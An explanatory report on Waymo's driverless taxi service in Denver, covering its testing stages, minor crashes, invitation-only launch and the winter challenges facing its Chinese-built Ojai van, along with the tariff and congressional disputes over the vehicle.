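# Waymo's driverless service in Denver and the Ojai robotaxi in winter

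## What Waymo is and why Denver's winter matters

Waymo is an American company that develops a self-driving system and uses it to run a taxi service. A passenger requests a car in an app, and it arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. On 1 September 2026 the company opened this service to the public in Denver, Colorado. It had never before offered public rides in a city that gets heavy snow every winter.

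TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* credits the website InsideEVs with noticing this. The claim can be checked against the eleven places Waymo already served, which Quartz (2026) listed in July 2026, drawing on the Denver Gazette. Four were in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio), two in California (San Francisco and Los Angeles) and two in Florida (Orlando and Miami); the others were Phoenix, Atlanta and Nashville. Nashville was the coldest of them, with under five inches of snow a year according to TNW. San Diego and Tampa, which opened on the same day as Denver, have almost no winter.

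When Waymo (2025) announced that it was coming to Denver, it cited years of winter driving in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. But test driving in snow is different from selling rides to the public in a car with no one behind the wheel.

### The company in late 2026

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns it, but outside investors have also put in large sums. A funding round in February 2026 raised $16 billion and valued Waymo at $126 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), and in October the company took out a $5 billion loan. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo, but the division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

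*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number of cities with public Waymo rides to 14. By the end of October, Hong counted 15, all in the United States, with 15 more American cities planned. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. By mid-November it claimed more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

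Safety recalls are the best evidence of the fleet's size, because a software fault tends to affect every car at once. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, recorded 3,791 vehicles in a recall that Waymo filed in May. Two more recalls in the autumn each covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took to be the whole national fleet. By these counts, the fleet grew about 18% in roughly half a year. Half a million weekly rides across 4,488 vehicles is around sixteen rides per vehicle per day, even counting cars in depots or out on tests.

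Most of this activity is in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to put the company's September total there at about 357,000 rides a week, roughly seven in ten of the national figure. In August, Waymo had only a "couple dozen" cars in Denver (The Colorado Sun, 2026), well under one percent of its fleet.

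This imbalance affects how to interpret Waymo's safety record. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but those figures run only through June 2026, before the Denver service opened. Nearly all of those miles must have been driven on streets that seldom or never see snow.

Waymo plans to expand north, though. It has announced service in Detroit, and TNW reports that Waymo will begin mapping Munich this autumn for a service in late 2027. If its cars cannot operate through a Denver winter, those cities will be much harder to serve year-round.

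### How the car drives

Waymo calls its system of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver, and can install it in different vehicles. In Denver, the public rides in the Ojai, an electric van from Geely's Zeekr brand.

Before Waymo carries passengers in Denver, its employees drive the city's streets to map them (The Colorado Sun, 2025). They produce a detailed three-dimensional map of fixed features such as lane edges, curbs, traffic signals and signs. On later trips, the car's computer matches sensor readings against this map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite navigation alone could.

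Three kinds of sensor detect what the map cannot contain. The Ojai's thirteen cameras capture color and fine detail, so the software can tell a red light from a green one. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, day or night. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves.

The sensors overlap deliberately. In the Denver Gazette's *Waymo's driverless cars will face big test in Denver*, Curtis Walker, who studies weather and transportation at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, explained that lidar and radar can fill in when rain or snow blocks the cameras. Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Texas and Florida, considers lidar a needless expense on a car that already has several cameras.

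The software then estimates what everyone else on the road will do. A cyclist ahead may ride straight or swing out to get around a parked van. The software gives each possibility a likelihood and revises it as the cyclist moves. From these estimates it computes a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and the car steers and brakes to match. It repeats this process many times a second. Every plan relies on an assumption about how hard the car can brake and turn, and on dry asphalt that limit hardly changes from day to day.

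Waymo's support staff get an alert when something looks odd, though no one steers the cars remotely or watches each one continuously. During The Colorado Sun's test ride in August, the van stood too long with a door open, and a voice came on to check on the passengers. Remote staff can also help when a car runs into trouble on the road. If a car is truly stuck, a local crew goes out, switches off the self-driving system and drives it away.

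Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that he rejects the word "autonomous" for this reason and would call the cars "highly automated". His objection is reasonable, and it matters more in winter because one bad storm can cause the same problem for every car in a city within the same hour, while the number of people available to help does not grow to match.

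### Driverless, and under what conditions

Waymo (2026) announced in July that it would soon drive "fully autonomously" in Denver, meaning without a human specialist behind the wheel. A plainer word for this is "driverless", which describes a car with no human in the driver's seat, even if someone is sitting in the back. A specialist is a Waymo worker who sits in the driver's seat during testing and can take control. The difference matters for any claim about snow, because a snowy mile driven with a specialist on board doesn't show what the car would have done alone.

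The service area is the mapped part of a city where the cars pick up and drop off riders. A self-driving system's operational design domain is the full set of conditions, including places, types of road and weather, that its engineers built it to handle. A street near downtown Denver can therefore be in the service area all year but outside the operational design domain on a snowy night.

In July 2025 David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated driverless operation in snow, including snow on the ground. When Waymo opened in Denver fourteen months later, it did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, as TNW noted. It had said that its vehicles come to a safe stop when conditions get bad enough.

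Waymo sets its own weather limits in Denver, whereas EU law would have required it to be clearer about them. Under the regulation that TNW describes, a vehicle's approval depends on its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), which includes weather limits. A car that reaches those limits must bring itself to a stable stop.

### How much it snows in Denver

Press reports usually put Denver's snowfall at 56 or 57 inches a year. TNW gives 56. The Denver Gazette gives 57, citing the Old Farmer's Almanac. A Colorado Sun fact-check also gives 57 and lists the National Weather Service's monthly snowfall record among its references. However, TNW also reports a lower 30-year normal of 47 inches for Denver's airport.

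The figures probably differ because they were measured in different places and over different years. The airport is farther out on the plains, while Waymo's Denver streets are closer to the foothills, where storms tend to leave more snow. A climate "normal" is an average over a fixed thirty years, currently 1991 to 2020. The higher figures seem to be averages over a much longer record that goes back to the nineteenth century and includes older weather stations nearer downtown. The press reports don't give the years their figures cover, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

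Which number is right hardly matters for judging Waymo, because even 47 inches of snow is more than nine times what Nashville gets. Denver is not an extreme case, though, since Truckee, a California mountain town where Waymo has tested its cars, averages over 200 inches a winter.

Denver's annual snowfall total is a poor guide to the road conditions a taxi faces. The snow season runs from about October into April, and sometimes May, but the snow arrives in separate storms with mild, sunny days between them, so a snow-covered street can be dry three days later.

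Much of the trouble comes between snowfalls, when snow melts in the afternoon sun, runs across the road and freezes after dark. The Denver Gazette lists these refrozen roads among the city's regular hazards, along with strong winds, large hail and potholes caused by repeated freezing and thawing. One side of a street may be dry while the side in a building's shadow stays icy. So a company that parks its cars during a snowfall until the sky clears avoids only part of the problem.

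Ordinary weather reports are too coarse to help much with this. Walker said that a fixed station at the airport is a weak basis for working out conditions downtown. He described an industry push to use driverless cars as moving weather stations that record conditions street by street, and said that Waymo already infers the weather from its vehicles' sensors.

Public rides began at the end of summer, so by early December 2026 the Denver service had operated through only the first weeks of its first snow season. This also limits what anyone can know yet about how it performs in winter.

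### What winter does to the task

Most obviously, snow can cover a camera and make other vehicles harder to see. Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for autonomy at the University of Colorado Boulder, welcomed Waymo's arrival but asked how its sensors would read snow-covered road signs and whether hail might damage the sensors on the roof.

Better sensors do little to improve a tire's grip. A car on ice can need several times its normal stopping distance, and a thin sheet of ice looks much like a wet road. A driving plan that is safe on dry asphalt becomes dangerous if the software overestimates how much grip the tires have.

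Snow also hides lane markings. The stored map helps here because it contains the position of each lane whether or not the paint is visible. Human drivers follow the tracks of the car ahead, which may run half a lane away from the markings. A robotaxi that kept exactly to the buried lane could therefore be out of line with the traffic around it.

Finally, Waymo has to keep the fleet running, which means charging and cleaning the cars and getting crews to any that are stuck, on the same bad roads. Weather has disrupted Waymo even in places with mild winters. The May recall concerned software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company suspended rides there in November ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week.

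## From test cars to paying riders, September 2025 to December 2026

Waymo announced on 2 September 2025 that it was coming to Denver, and it gave its first public rides there on 1 September 2026. During that year, its staff first drove the cars themselves, then sat in them while the software drove, and finally let the cars drive empty.

### Mapping with people at the wheel

Waymo at first said it would come to Denver in the fall to "lay the groundwork" for a driverless service at some later time, using Jaguar I-PACE cars and Zeekr RT vans. The Jaguars carried the fifth generation of the Waymo Driver, and the vans, which Waymo later renamed the Ojai, were to carry the sixth.

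According to CBS News Colorado's *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver*, the first fleet was about a dozen vehicles driven by people. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, could not tell the station how long it would take to go driverless. About a month later Westword, a Denver news outlet, described the fleet as a dozen white Jaguars, so any vans in the city were few or had not yet arrived.

These cars were there to map the streets and collect data on local driving patterns. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026*, Waymo was still doing this and had no date for the next step, letting the software drive with a person on board.

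### Driving with a specialist

By January 2026, Waymo had begun testing how its software copes with Denver, with a specialist in the driver's seat to correct it. One of its cars was in a minor crash there that month, and NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles. In the filing, republished by the website Platform Aeronaut as *Report 30270-13816* (2026), Waymo described the car as driving through Denver "in autonomous mode" with a test driver aboard.

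The car was a Zeekr, so at least one of the vans was in Denver by January, although Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* in March described the boxy, powder-blue Ojai as a new sight in the city. Waymo's January filing lists the van's software as fifth generation, which may be a clerical error. Waymo had planned to use the sixth generation in this model, and a June filing about another Denver Zeekr lists it.

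The specialists stayed for about half a year. Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* reported in spring that people were in the driver's seats of both the SUVs and the vans, and they were still there on 8 July. Employees then moved to the passenger seat before the cars ran empty, according to Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis*. Waymo's own announcements don't mention this step, which can have lasted only a few weeks because the cars were running empty by mid-August.

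### The opening slipped, and Waymo gave no reason

Waymo originally planned to open its Denver service to the public "early in 2026". By December 2025 it said only that the service would launch sometime in the coming year, and by March 2026 it said "later this year", without an estimated date. Even if "early" includes all of March, the first public riders came five months late.

Waymo has given no public reason for this. There are two possible explanations, though Waymo denied that either was holding it up. One is that Denver had an unusually warm, dry winter, which left Waymo little snow to test its cars in. But Karp told Westword in March that the company was learning from snow elsewhere and still expected to open that year.

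The other possible cause of the delay is the recalls. In July, Westword's *No-mo drivers* noted that the rollout was late and immediately afterward mentioned two recalls, of about 3,800 vehicles each, that Waymo had made since setting its target. The first, in May, was over standing water, and the second, in June, came after several cars had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. *Not pumping the brakes*, by the television station Denver7, reported that Waymo had told the station the June recall would not change its Denver schedule. The timing also suggests that the recalls were not the original cause, since Waymo had dropped "early in 2026" at least two months before the first one. They could still have added to the existing delay.

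If Waymo began driving autonomously in Denver around the turn of the year, an opening in early 2026 would have left a couple of months for a stage of testing that took about six. In July Karp told The Colorado Sun that the company had spent its months in Denver familiarizing the software with the city, setting up local teams and meeting community groups. His account doesn't explain why the first estimate was so far off.

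### The July announcement

On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would "soon" begin driving without a specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Employees would ride first. The company expected to welcome the public "soon" but gave no date.

Karp told Westword that driverless rides for employees would start "in a matter of weeks", a more specific promise than Waymo's post made. He said these rides would cover only certain neighborhoods, including RiNo (an arts district north of downtown), Baker and Cherry Creek. When The Colorado Sun pressed for a public date, the answer was again "later this year". Waymo would not say how many employees it had in Denver, so outsiders can't tell how large the employee trial was.

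This time the company kept to its schedule. The Colorado Sun reported that by the third week of August the Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month, which puts the first rides within about two weeks of the announcement. The vans often drove with nobody inside.

Chris Bonelli, Waymo's product communications manager, told the newspaper that the company was still preparing the depots where it would charge, clean and service the cars, and was refining ride quality and navigation. He said it also had to meet internal targets for safety and rider experience before opening to the public.

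### What reporters saw in August

Waymo gave local journalists rides on 18 August. It chose the route, a round trip of about twenty minutes from Alamo Placita Park to Washington Park. They all described the van as comfortable and cautious. The Colorado Sun's reporter found it smooth and a little slow, because it kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at every stop sign.

Westword's reporter noticed that the van drove carefully around pedestrians. It slowed well below the speed limit when it passed anyone standing at the roadside, and it crossed a dashed lane line to leave room for a man getting into a parked car. The braking made the ride slightly jerky, though no worse than with an average human driver. The built-in voice assistant, Google's Gemini, failed to play music on request.

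Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) also describes a ride over the same route that month. Another car left the van stranded in an intersection as the light turned red, so the van checked behind itself and reversed back over the line. Later it stopped for a woman who seemed about to cross outside a crosswalk. She waved it on twice, but it didn't move, so she threw up her hands and crossed.

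In that last episode, the software may not have interpreted the wave correctly, or it may have done so and still waited because the woman could have stepped out. A human driver would probably have gone, and the car held up traffic in both directions by waiting.

Bryan's Denver7 report, *Waymo driverless robotaxis are coming to Denver later this year*, describes a side street that tree trimmers had blocked. In such a case, the car can contact Waymo's remote staff. Bonelli said the suggestion was a three-point turn, and that the van then went back the way it had come and found another route.

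These rides are weak evidence of how the service performs from day to day. Axios' reporter made the same point about a single short demonstration the company had arranged. The rides do show how the cars behave around pedestrians, which became important nine days later.

### Crashes and a stuck car

Waymo's vehicles had at least three collisions in Denver before the public opening, all of them minor. Another car got stuck for about an hour. Weather was not a reported factor in any of these incidents.

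The January crash happened at 1:18 p.m. in clear weather. A Waymo van was driving itself through a construction zone when it began to move right, toward the curb. The test driver took over, steered closer to the curb, "briefly accelerated forward" and then braked. The van hit the back of a parked pickup truck at 6 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The Colorado Sun concluded that the automated driving system wasn't to blame, which is fair because the test driver had pressed the accelerator.

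A second filing, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15666* (2026), is harder to interpret. One night in June, a Waymo was driving itself along Columbine Street and began to pull toward the curb with its turn signal on. The van then "transitioned to manual mode" during the maneuver, and its front touched a parked SUV at 3 mph. Waymo recorded the self-driving system as not engaged at the moment of impact. The specialist may have steered badly, or may have taken control too late to correct a bad approach by the software. The filing doesn't give the time between the handover and the contact, so it can't show which explanation is right.

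Both contacts happened while the van was pulling over and a person was taking control. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A driverless taxi has no such handover, but it pulls over to the curb at the start and end of nearly every trip.

In early August, a Waymo car got stuck for roughly an hour on Colfax Avenue, a busy street with long-running roadworks. There was no collision. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), the car made several U-turns among the works and finally stopped in a travel lane. Westword had ended its July article by wondering how the cars would handle this street. Cones and closed lanes are routine for a city taxi, not the unusual situations that engineers call "edge cases". Waymo had already recalled its fleet in June over construction zones on freeways.

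The third collision was the first in Denver to involve an empty Waymo driving itself. At about 2:30 p.m. on Thursday 27 August, the Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue at Delaware Street, and a car stopped behind it. The driver of a third car hit the second and pushed it into the back of the Waymo. Nobody was seriously hurt. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that police cited the third car's driver for following too closely and saw no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash.

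The two human drivers told CBS that the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one reported seeing nobody crossing. Waymo said a pedestrian was waiting at the curb and then crossed safely. It also told Denver7 that its car was at a complete stop, according to *What to do if you're in a crash with a Waymo*. The intersection has no painted crosswalk, but Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at unmarked crosswalks too.

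Both versions could be largely true. The reporters who rode in August saw the vans brake for people who were only standing near the road, and a driver watching the bumper ahead could easily miss a person on the curb. Legal fault is clear enough here, but a car that often stops where a human would keep going depends on the drivers behind it leaving enough space, and they will need to leave much more on an icy street.

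Denver police called this the first reported Waymo collision in the city. This is consistent with the federal filings, because the two earlier contacts were slow bumps against parked vehicles and neither filing names an investigating police agency. In most crashes involving these cars, as in this one, someone else hits them. The Colorado Sun cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, which found that in two-thirds of crashes involving an autonomous vehicle, that vehicle neither did the striking nor contributed most to the crash.

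Waymo was about to open in a city with many doubters. The Colorado Polling Institute surveyed 400 likely Denver voters between 11 and 15 August. Axios reported that 58% were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi, 32% were likely to, and 10% had already ridden in one. Axios described the 58% as a share of those who had never ridden, but the three figures add up to 100%, so it is probably a share of everyone polled.

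### Public rides, by invitation

On Tuesday 1 September, Waymo began carrying members of the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but not in Las Vegas, the fourth city in the July announcement. Waymo had gone driverless in Las Vegas in July, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*, so the city had not fallen behind in testing. In mid-August the company was still inviting people there to sign up for the first rides.

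Electrek also wrote, incorrectly, that anyone could now hail a car. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* said that the company would "steadily offer more and more riders" access as it worked toward opening to everyone. People had to download the app, join a list and wait for a message, and tens of thousands in Denver had done so. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* reported that Waymo did not disclose how many it would admit at first, or when it would admit them all.

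The size of the fleet helps explain the queue. Prentzel, reporting for The Colorado Sun, was told of "dozens" of cars for about 60 square miles. In August The Colorado Sun gave national figures of half a million rides a week and 3,500 cars, or about 20 rides per car per day, somewhat more than the later recall counts imply. At that rate, fifty cars in Denver could provide about 1,000 rides a day and would need 20 days to give 20,000 people one ride each.

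People may have been able to get in sooner by subscribing to Waymo Premier, which Waymo introduced in June for $29.99 a month. Its benefits include early access in new cities and priority for pickups.

Invited riders could call a car at any hour or schedule one up to an hour ahead. Waymo said fares would be "comparable" to those of other ride-hailing services and would vary with demand and the time of day. The app shows an estimated fare before the trip, and an unexpected detour doesn't raise it. There is no tipping.

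The closest available price comparison is national. According to RideWise, a fare-comparison tool, the average Waymo ride in 2026 cost $19.69, 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft. That implies about $17.40 for Uber and $15.50 for Lyft, so a normal tip to the driver would close the gap with Uber but perhaps not with Lyft. No comparable averages or waiting times have appeared for Denver. The service was running later in the month, when Paterson (2026) tried it for the KUNC public radio story *Waymo has arrived in Denver*.

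### October to December

Waymo does not appear to have opened Denver to everyone by early December 2026. Its news page had no such announcement as of 5 October, and no report of a full opening has surfaced since. Three cities that opened earlier in the year show how long the invitation stage can last. The Texas dates come from the same news page, and Waymo (2026) announced Nashville's full opening in June.

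| City | First public riders, by invitation | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | two to three months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | five to six months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | about six months |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | not announced | over three months so far |

Denver would have opened fully in November at Nashville's pace, but at the pace of the Texas cities it would open fully in February or March 2027, in the middle of the snow season.

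The invitation stage can still involve many riders. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it dropped the waiting list in those cities. It has not published a similar total for Denver.

Denver took twelve months from announcement to its first invited riders, compared with roughly seven in Dallas. The Colorado Sun noted that Dallas had taken 13 months from announcement to full opening, and by that measure Denver looked about on schedule in August.

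The exact number of cars in Denver that autumn is unknown too. Waymo had about a dozen there in September 2025, and a year later it would say only "dozens". It plans to expand to hundreds as ridership grows, to avoid filling the streets with empty vans before people are comfortable using them.

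## The Ojai, the Geely-built vehicle used in Denver

Denver's first public riders all rode in Ojais. Geely, the Chinese group that owns the Zeekr brand, builds the van's body, battery, motor and cabin, and Waymo adds the self-driving system. Waymo's claims about snow mostly concern that system. The Chinese-built base vehicle exposes the Denver service to American trade policy.

### Design and assembly

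Waymo and Geely announced the project in December 2021. Waymo's Jaguars are ordinary cars with sensors added, but this vehicle was planned as a taxi from the start. Waymo (2021) described a flat floor, a low step and no B-pillar, the post that normally separates a car's front and rear doors. A Geely center in Gothenburg, Sweden, engineered the vehicle, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo can therefore call the van Swedish-designed, although its critics in Washington describe it as Chinese.

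Geely builds the van in Ningbo, China. Series production had begun by March 2025, when Zeekr filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) to recall one van. Waymo was calling the vehicle the Ojai by January 2026, but federal records still use its old name, the RT. Block (2026) registered that year's model with NHTSA under the old name on Zeekr's behalf, in *Vehicle Identification Number Deciphering Information for RT vehicles*.

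The vans arrive at the Port of Los Angeles without sensors, self-driving computers or an internet connection. Waymo and Magna, a large car-parts supplier, install these at Waymo's plant in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo set a target of tens of thousands of vehicles a year for the plant in *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). In August, nearly 1,000 Ojais were parked at the plant, hundreds of them ready for service, according to Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US*. Denver had a couple dozen at the time, so a shortage of vans can't explain its small fleet.

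### The cabin and the steering wheel

The Ojai's two wide doors slide apart like an elevator's. Passengers step onto a flat floor and can hold a handle built into the seat. The controls have braille labels, and three screens let riders choose the music and the temperature.

Waymo promised in 2021 that passengers would one day ride without a steering wheel or pedals in the cabin. A 2022 prototype in a Los Angeles car museum has five seats and a removable steering wheel. The vans in Denver have a fixed wheel. They carry four people because Waymo keeps passengers out of the driver's seat. If someone grabs the wheel, the van resists the turn and support staff tell the person to let go.

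Removing the steering wheel would make room for a fifth passenger, but The Colorado Sun reported that Waymo would need an exemption from NHTSA to do it. Federal rules cap such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year, according to *Duffy Proposes Raising AV Exemptions Over 2,500 as Waymo-Zeekr Ojai Debuts*, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants to raise the cap. Waymo imported more vans than that in the first seven months of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let manufacturers leave out manual controls.

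The steering wheel is useful in a Denver winter because Waymo's local crews need it to drive a stuck van away. A van without one would probably need a tow truck.

### What Waymo has published about the van in winter

Bonelli told The Colorado Sun in August that the Ojai "was designed for snow", citing self-cleaning sensor housings and heaters that keep ice off them. Karp told Westword that the newest Waymo Driver could keep operating in more extreme winter weather. Both were talking about equipment that Waymo adds in Arizona. Neither explained how well the van itself can pull away from an icy curb or stop on a snowy hill.

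Waymo does not appear to have published which wheels the motor drives. Petersen Automotive Museum's *2022 Zeekr CM1e Prototype* lists a single 310-kilowatt rear motor that drives the rear wheels. The production van's motor produces only 200 kilowatts (268 horsepower), according to *Waymo Ojai*, a copy of a Wikipedia article that cites US certification documents. Geely evidently changed the motor after 2022, so the prototype is an unreliable guide to the rest of the drivetrain. Still, a single motor suggests that the van has two driven wheels, whereas an all-wheel-drive car would have four to pull it out of a snowy parking space.

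Kothari, a writer for the website InsideEVs, expects electric drive to help in Denver because it can shift power between wheels within a split second of sensing a slip. Electric motors do react faster than engines, but a van with one motor has to brake the spinning wheel to send more force to the other. Quick power control also does little for stopping distance, which depends mainly on the tires.

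Waymo hasn't said publicly which tires the Denver vans use or whether it changes them for winter. This is probably the most important missing fact about the vehicle, because warm-weather rubber stiffens in the cold and winter tires grip snow noticeably better. Ground clearance is also unknown. A low floor is convenient for someone with a suitcase, but it may leave less room above frozen ruts and the ridges that snowplows leave.

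The Wikipedia copy gives the battery's capacity as 93 kilowatt-hours, again from certification documents, while InsideEVs reported that it was believed to be 76. The larger figure seems better sourced, though it is second-hand. Waymo has not published a range. Cold weather shortens any electric car's range, because the battery performs worse and some of its energy goes to heating the cabin. InsideEVs noted that range matters less for a taxi, which makes short trips and can return to a depot. The Ojai's 800-volt electrical system also allows fast charging.

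Range matters more when a car can't get back to the depot. Quartz reported that in July, a group of Waymo's cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out. A van stuck in a Denver snowstorm would also have to heat its cabin and sensors. Waymo hasn't said how the cabin heater works. A heat pump, which moves warmth in from outside, would usually use less electricity than a resistance heater, which turns electricity directly into heat.

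A new version of the van came out in October with a silver exterior, different seats, carpet and a wireless phone charger. Waymo announced no change to the battery, motor or tires. It planned to use this version first in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's regulator in January, seven months before the Denver opening, gave the Ojai the same operational design domain as the older Jaguar. That domain covered all rain and fog but excluded driverless operation when there was widespread snow or ice on the road. Those limits apply to California, and Waymo may have set different ones for Denver.

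### Whether Denver was the Ojai's first city

Denver was one of the first cities where Waymo said it would use the Ojai. When Waymo announced its Denver plans in September 2025, it said it would bring the van along with Jaguars. By late May 2026, its employees had been taking driverless trips in the Ojai for months. Selected members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles then began riding in it, and Waymo listed Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as the next cities.

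Those early rides were free because Waymo did not yet have California's permission to charge. The state granted permission on 14 August, and within about a week Waymo had opened the Ojai to all its riders in the three cities. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported about 300 Ojais in commercial use. Public rides in Denver began on 1 September.

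According to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026), Denver and San Diego were the first two markets that Waymo served only with Ojais. Riders in the three earlier cities might get a Jaguar instead, and Tampa had only Jaguars. San Diego dropped its waiting list on 14 October, while Denver was still inviting riders in stages, so San Diego was also ahead in opening to the public, if that means anyone can request a ride. Denver was the sole first market only in having a snowy winter.

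Because Waymo uses only Ojais in Denver, the service's first winter there will test only the sixth-generation Driver, unless Waymo brings the Jaguars back. Anything that cuts off the supply of Ojais would also affect Denver more than a city with both vehicles.

### What the van costs after tariffs

Customs records suggest that Zeekr shipped more than 3,200 of the vans to the United States between 2024 and early August 2026, over 2,600 of them in 2026. ImportGenius, which analyzes shipping documents, compiled these figures for Forbes. Waymo hasn't confirmed them, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the vehicle. The research firm MoffettNathanson expected the total to reach 5,000 by the end of the year.

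The United States charges a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, plus other duties. Newmobility.news reports a total of 127.5%, citing Forbes, but AutoTechInsight gives 102.5%, also citing Forbes. The lower figure may leave out the 25% general tariff on imported cars that the US introduced in 2025, which would explain the difference.

Waymo has not disclosed what it pays for a van. Axios cites an estimate of $38,000 before tariffs and $78,000 after, while Forbes assumed $39,000 before tariffs and calculated $89,000 after. Waymo's own equipment adds about $20,000, so a finished Ojai costs between $98,000 and $109,000 by these estimates. Using the Forbes figures, tariffs add $50,000 per van, or about $130 million for the vans that arrived in the first seven months of 2026.

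That is expensive for a base vehicle, but Electrek expects the finished van to cost less than half as much as the Jaguar robotaxi it replaces. Waymo also developed its sixth-generation hardware around this van, so switching to another vehicle would also cost money.

### The federal rule on Chinese car technology

A tariff only makes the van more expensive, but a rule that the US Commerce Department finalized in January 2025 could stop the imports. The rule covers "connected vehicles", which are cars that exchange data with outside networks. It bars Chinese-linked software starting with model year 2027 and Chinese-linked hardware starting with model year 2030, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). Carmakers usually start selling a model year before the calendar year begins, so the software ban is already starting to take effect.

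Waymo maintains that it complies with the rule because Zeekr supplies only a basic vehicle and Waymo installs the self-driving and communications technology in Arizona. *Waymo says its china made next gen robotaxi is still a go* reports that, days after the government finalized the rule, the company told The Verge it did not expect any effect on the Zeekr van. Nobody appears to have tested Waymo's interpretation. As of 25 November 2026, FutureSearch had found no public Commerce Department opinion against Waymo's approach, but that does not mean the department has approved it.

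The department can also authorize individual companies. In June, the Office of Congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) published a letter objecting to such an authorization for a foreign carmaker with significant Chinese ties. The company was apparently Volvo, which Geely also controls.

### Objections in Congress

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the United States was "locked in a race with Chinese companies" over self-driving cars. Carscoops reported that Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, pointed out the irony. Gadget Review's *Meet Ojai, Waymo's New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* quotes him accusing Waymo of "getting in bed with China". SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo defended itself by saying that the van's design was Swedish and that Waymo would install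 the self-driving system in America.

Senator Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in April. It would ban the import and sale of connected vehicles made in China even if an American company had removed the Chinese electronics or installed its own. A summary from Moreno's office, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), names Geely and warns that such cars could track people, map infrastructure or be controlled remotely.

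Removing the Chinese communications equipment is a reasonable answer to much of the security concern, because a van without a Chinese modem or software would have trouble sending data to Beijing. But the bill's supporters also want to protect American manufacturing, and replacing equipment in Arizona does not change where Geely builds the van. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026) lists American jobs first among its reasons for supporting the bill.

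The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill on 22 July. Its version would give established commercial fleets, probably including Waymo's, until model year 2030 to comply. In late November Moreno claimed 61 sponsors in the Senate and said negotiators had agreed on the main terms. Neither chamber had held a floor vote by 26 November, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. FutureSearch put the chance of some federal restriction on Waymo's imports by the end of June 2027 at 48%.

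Waymo told Axios that it supported the bill's "broader aims" and intended to comply with its protections, but did not say it would stop buying from Zeekr.

A ban on imports and sales would threaten the Denver service only gradually, as vans wore out or crashed and Waymo couldn't replace them with new ones. The ban would not by itself take existing vans off the city's streets, and Waymo has already imported several thousand, far more than it plans to run in Colorado.

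### The Hyundai IONIQ 5

Waymo's second vehicle for the sixth-generation Driver is the Hyundai IONIQ 5, an electric car built in Georgia. If Congress blocks the Ojai, Axios expects that the IONIQ 5 could replace it in the United States and that Waymo could send later Zeekr vans to its services abroad.

The Hyundai IONIQ 5 was at an earlier stage than the Ojai in 2026. On 8 July, in the post announcing driverless operation in Denver, Waymo said the IONIQ 5 had begun driving itself with a specialist on board. It was still being tested on 1 September, and Waymo has announced no plan to use it in Denver.

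Moving the Waymo Driver to a different car also requires Waymo to repeat some of the winter work. The Hyundai has a different weight and shape, and probably different tires and brakes, so it will not stop or slide exactly as the van does. Waymo would also have to check how snow and road spray collect on sensors mounted on a different body.

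## How snow and ice degrade the sensors, and what the hardware does about it

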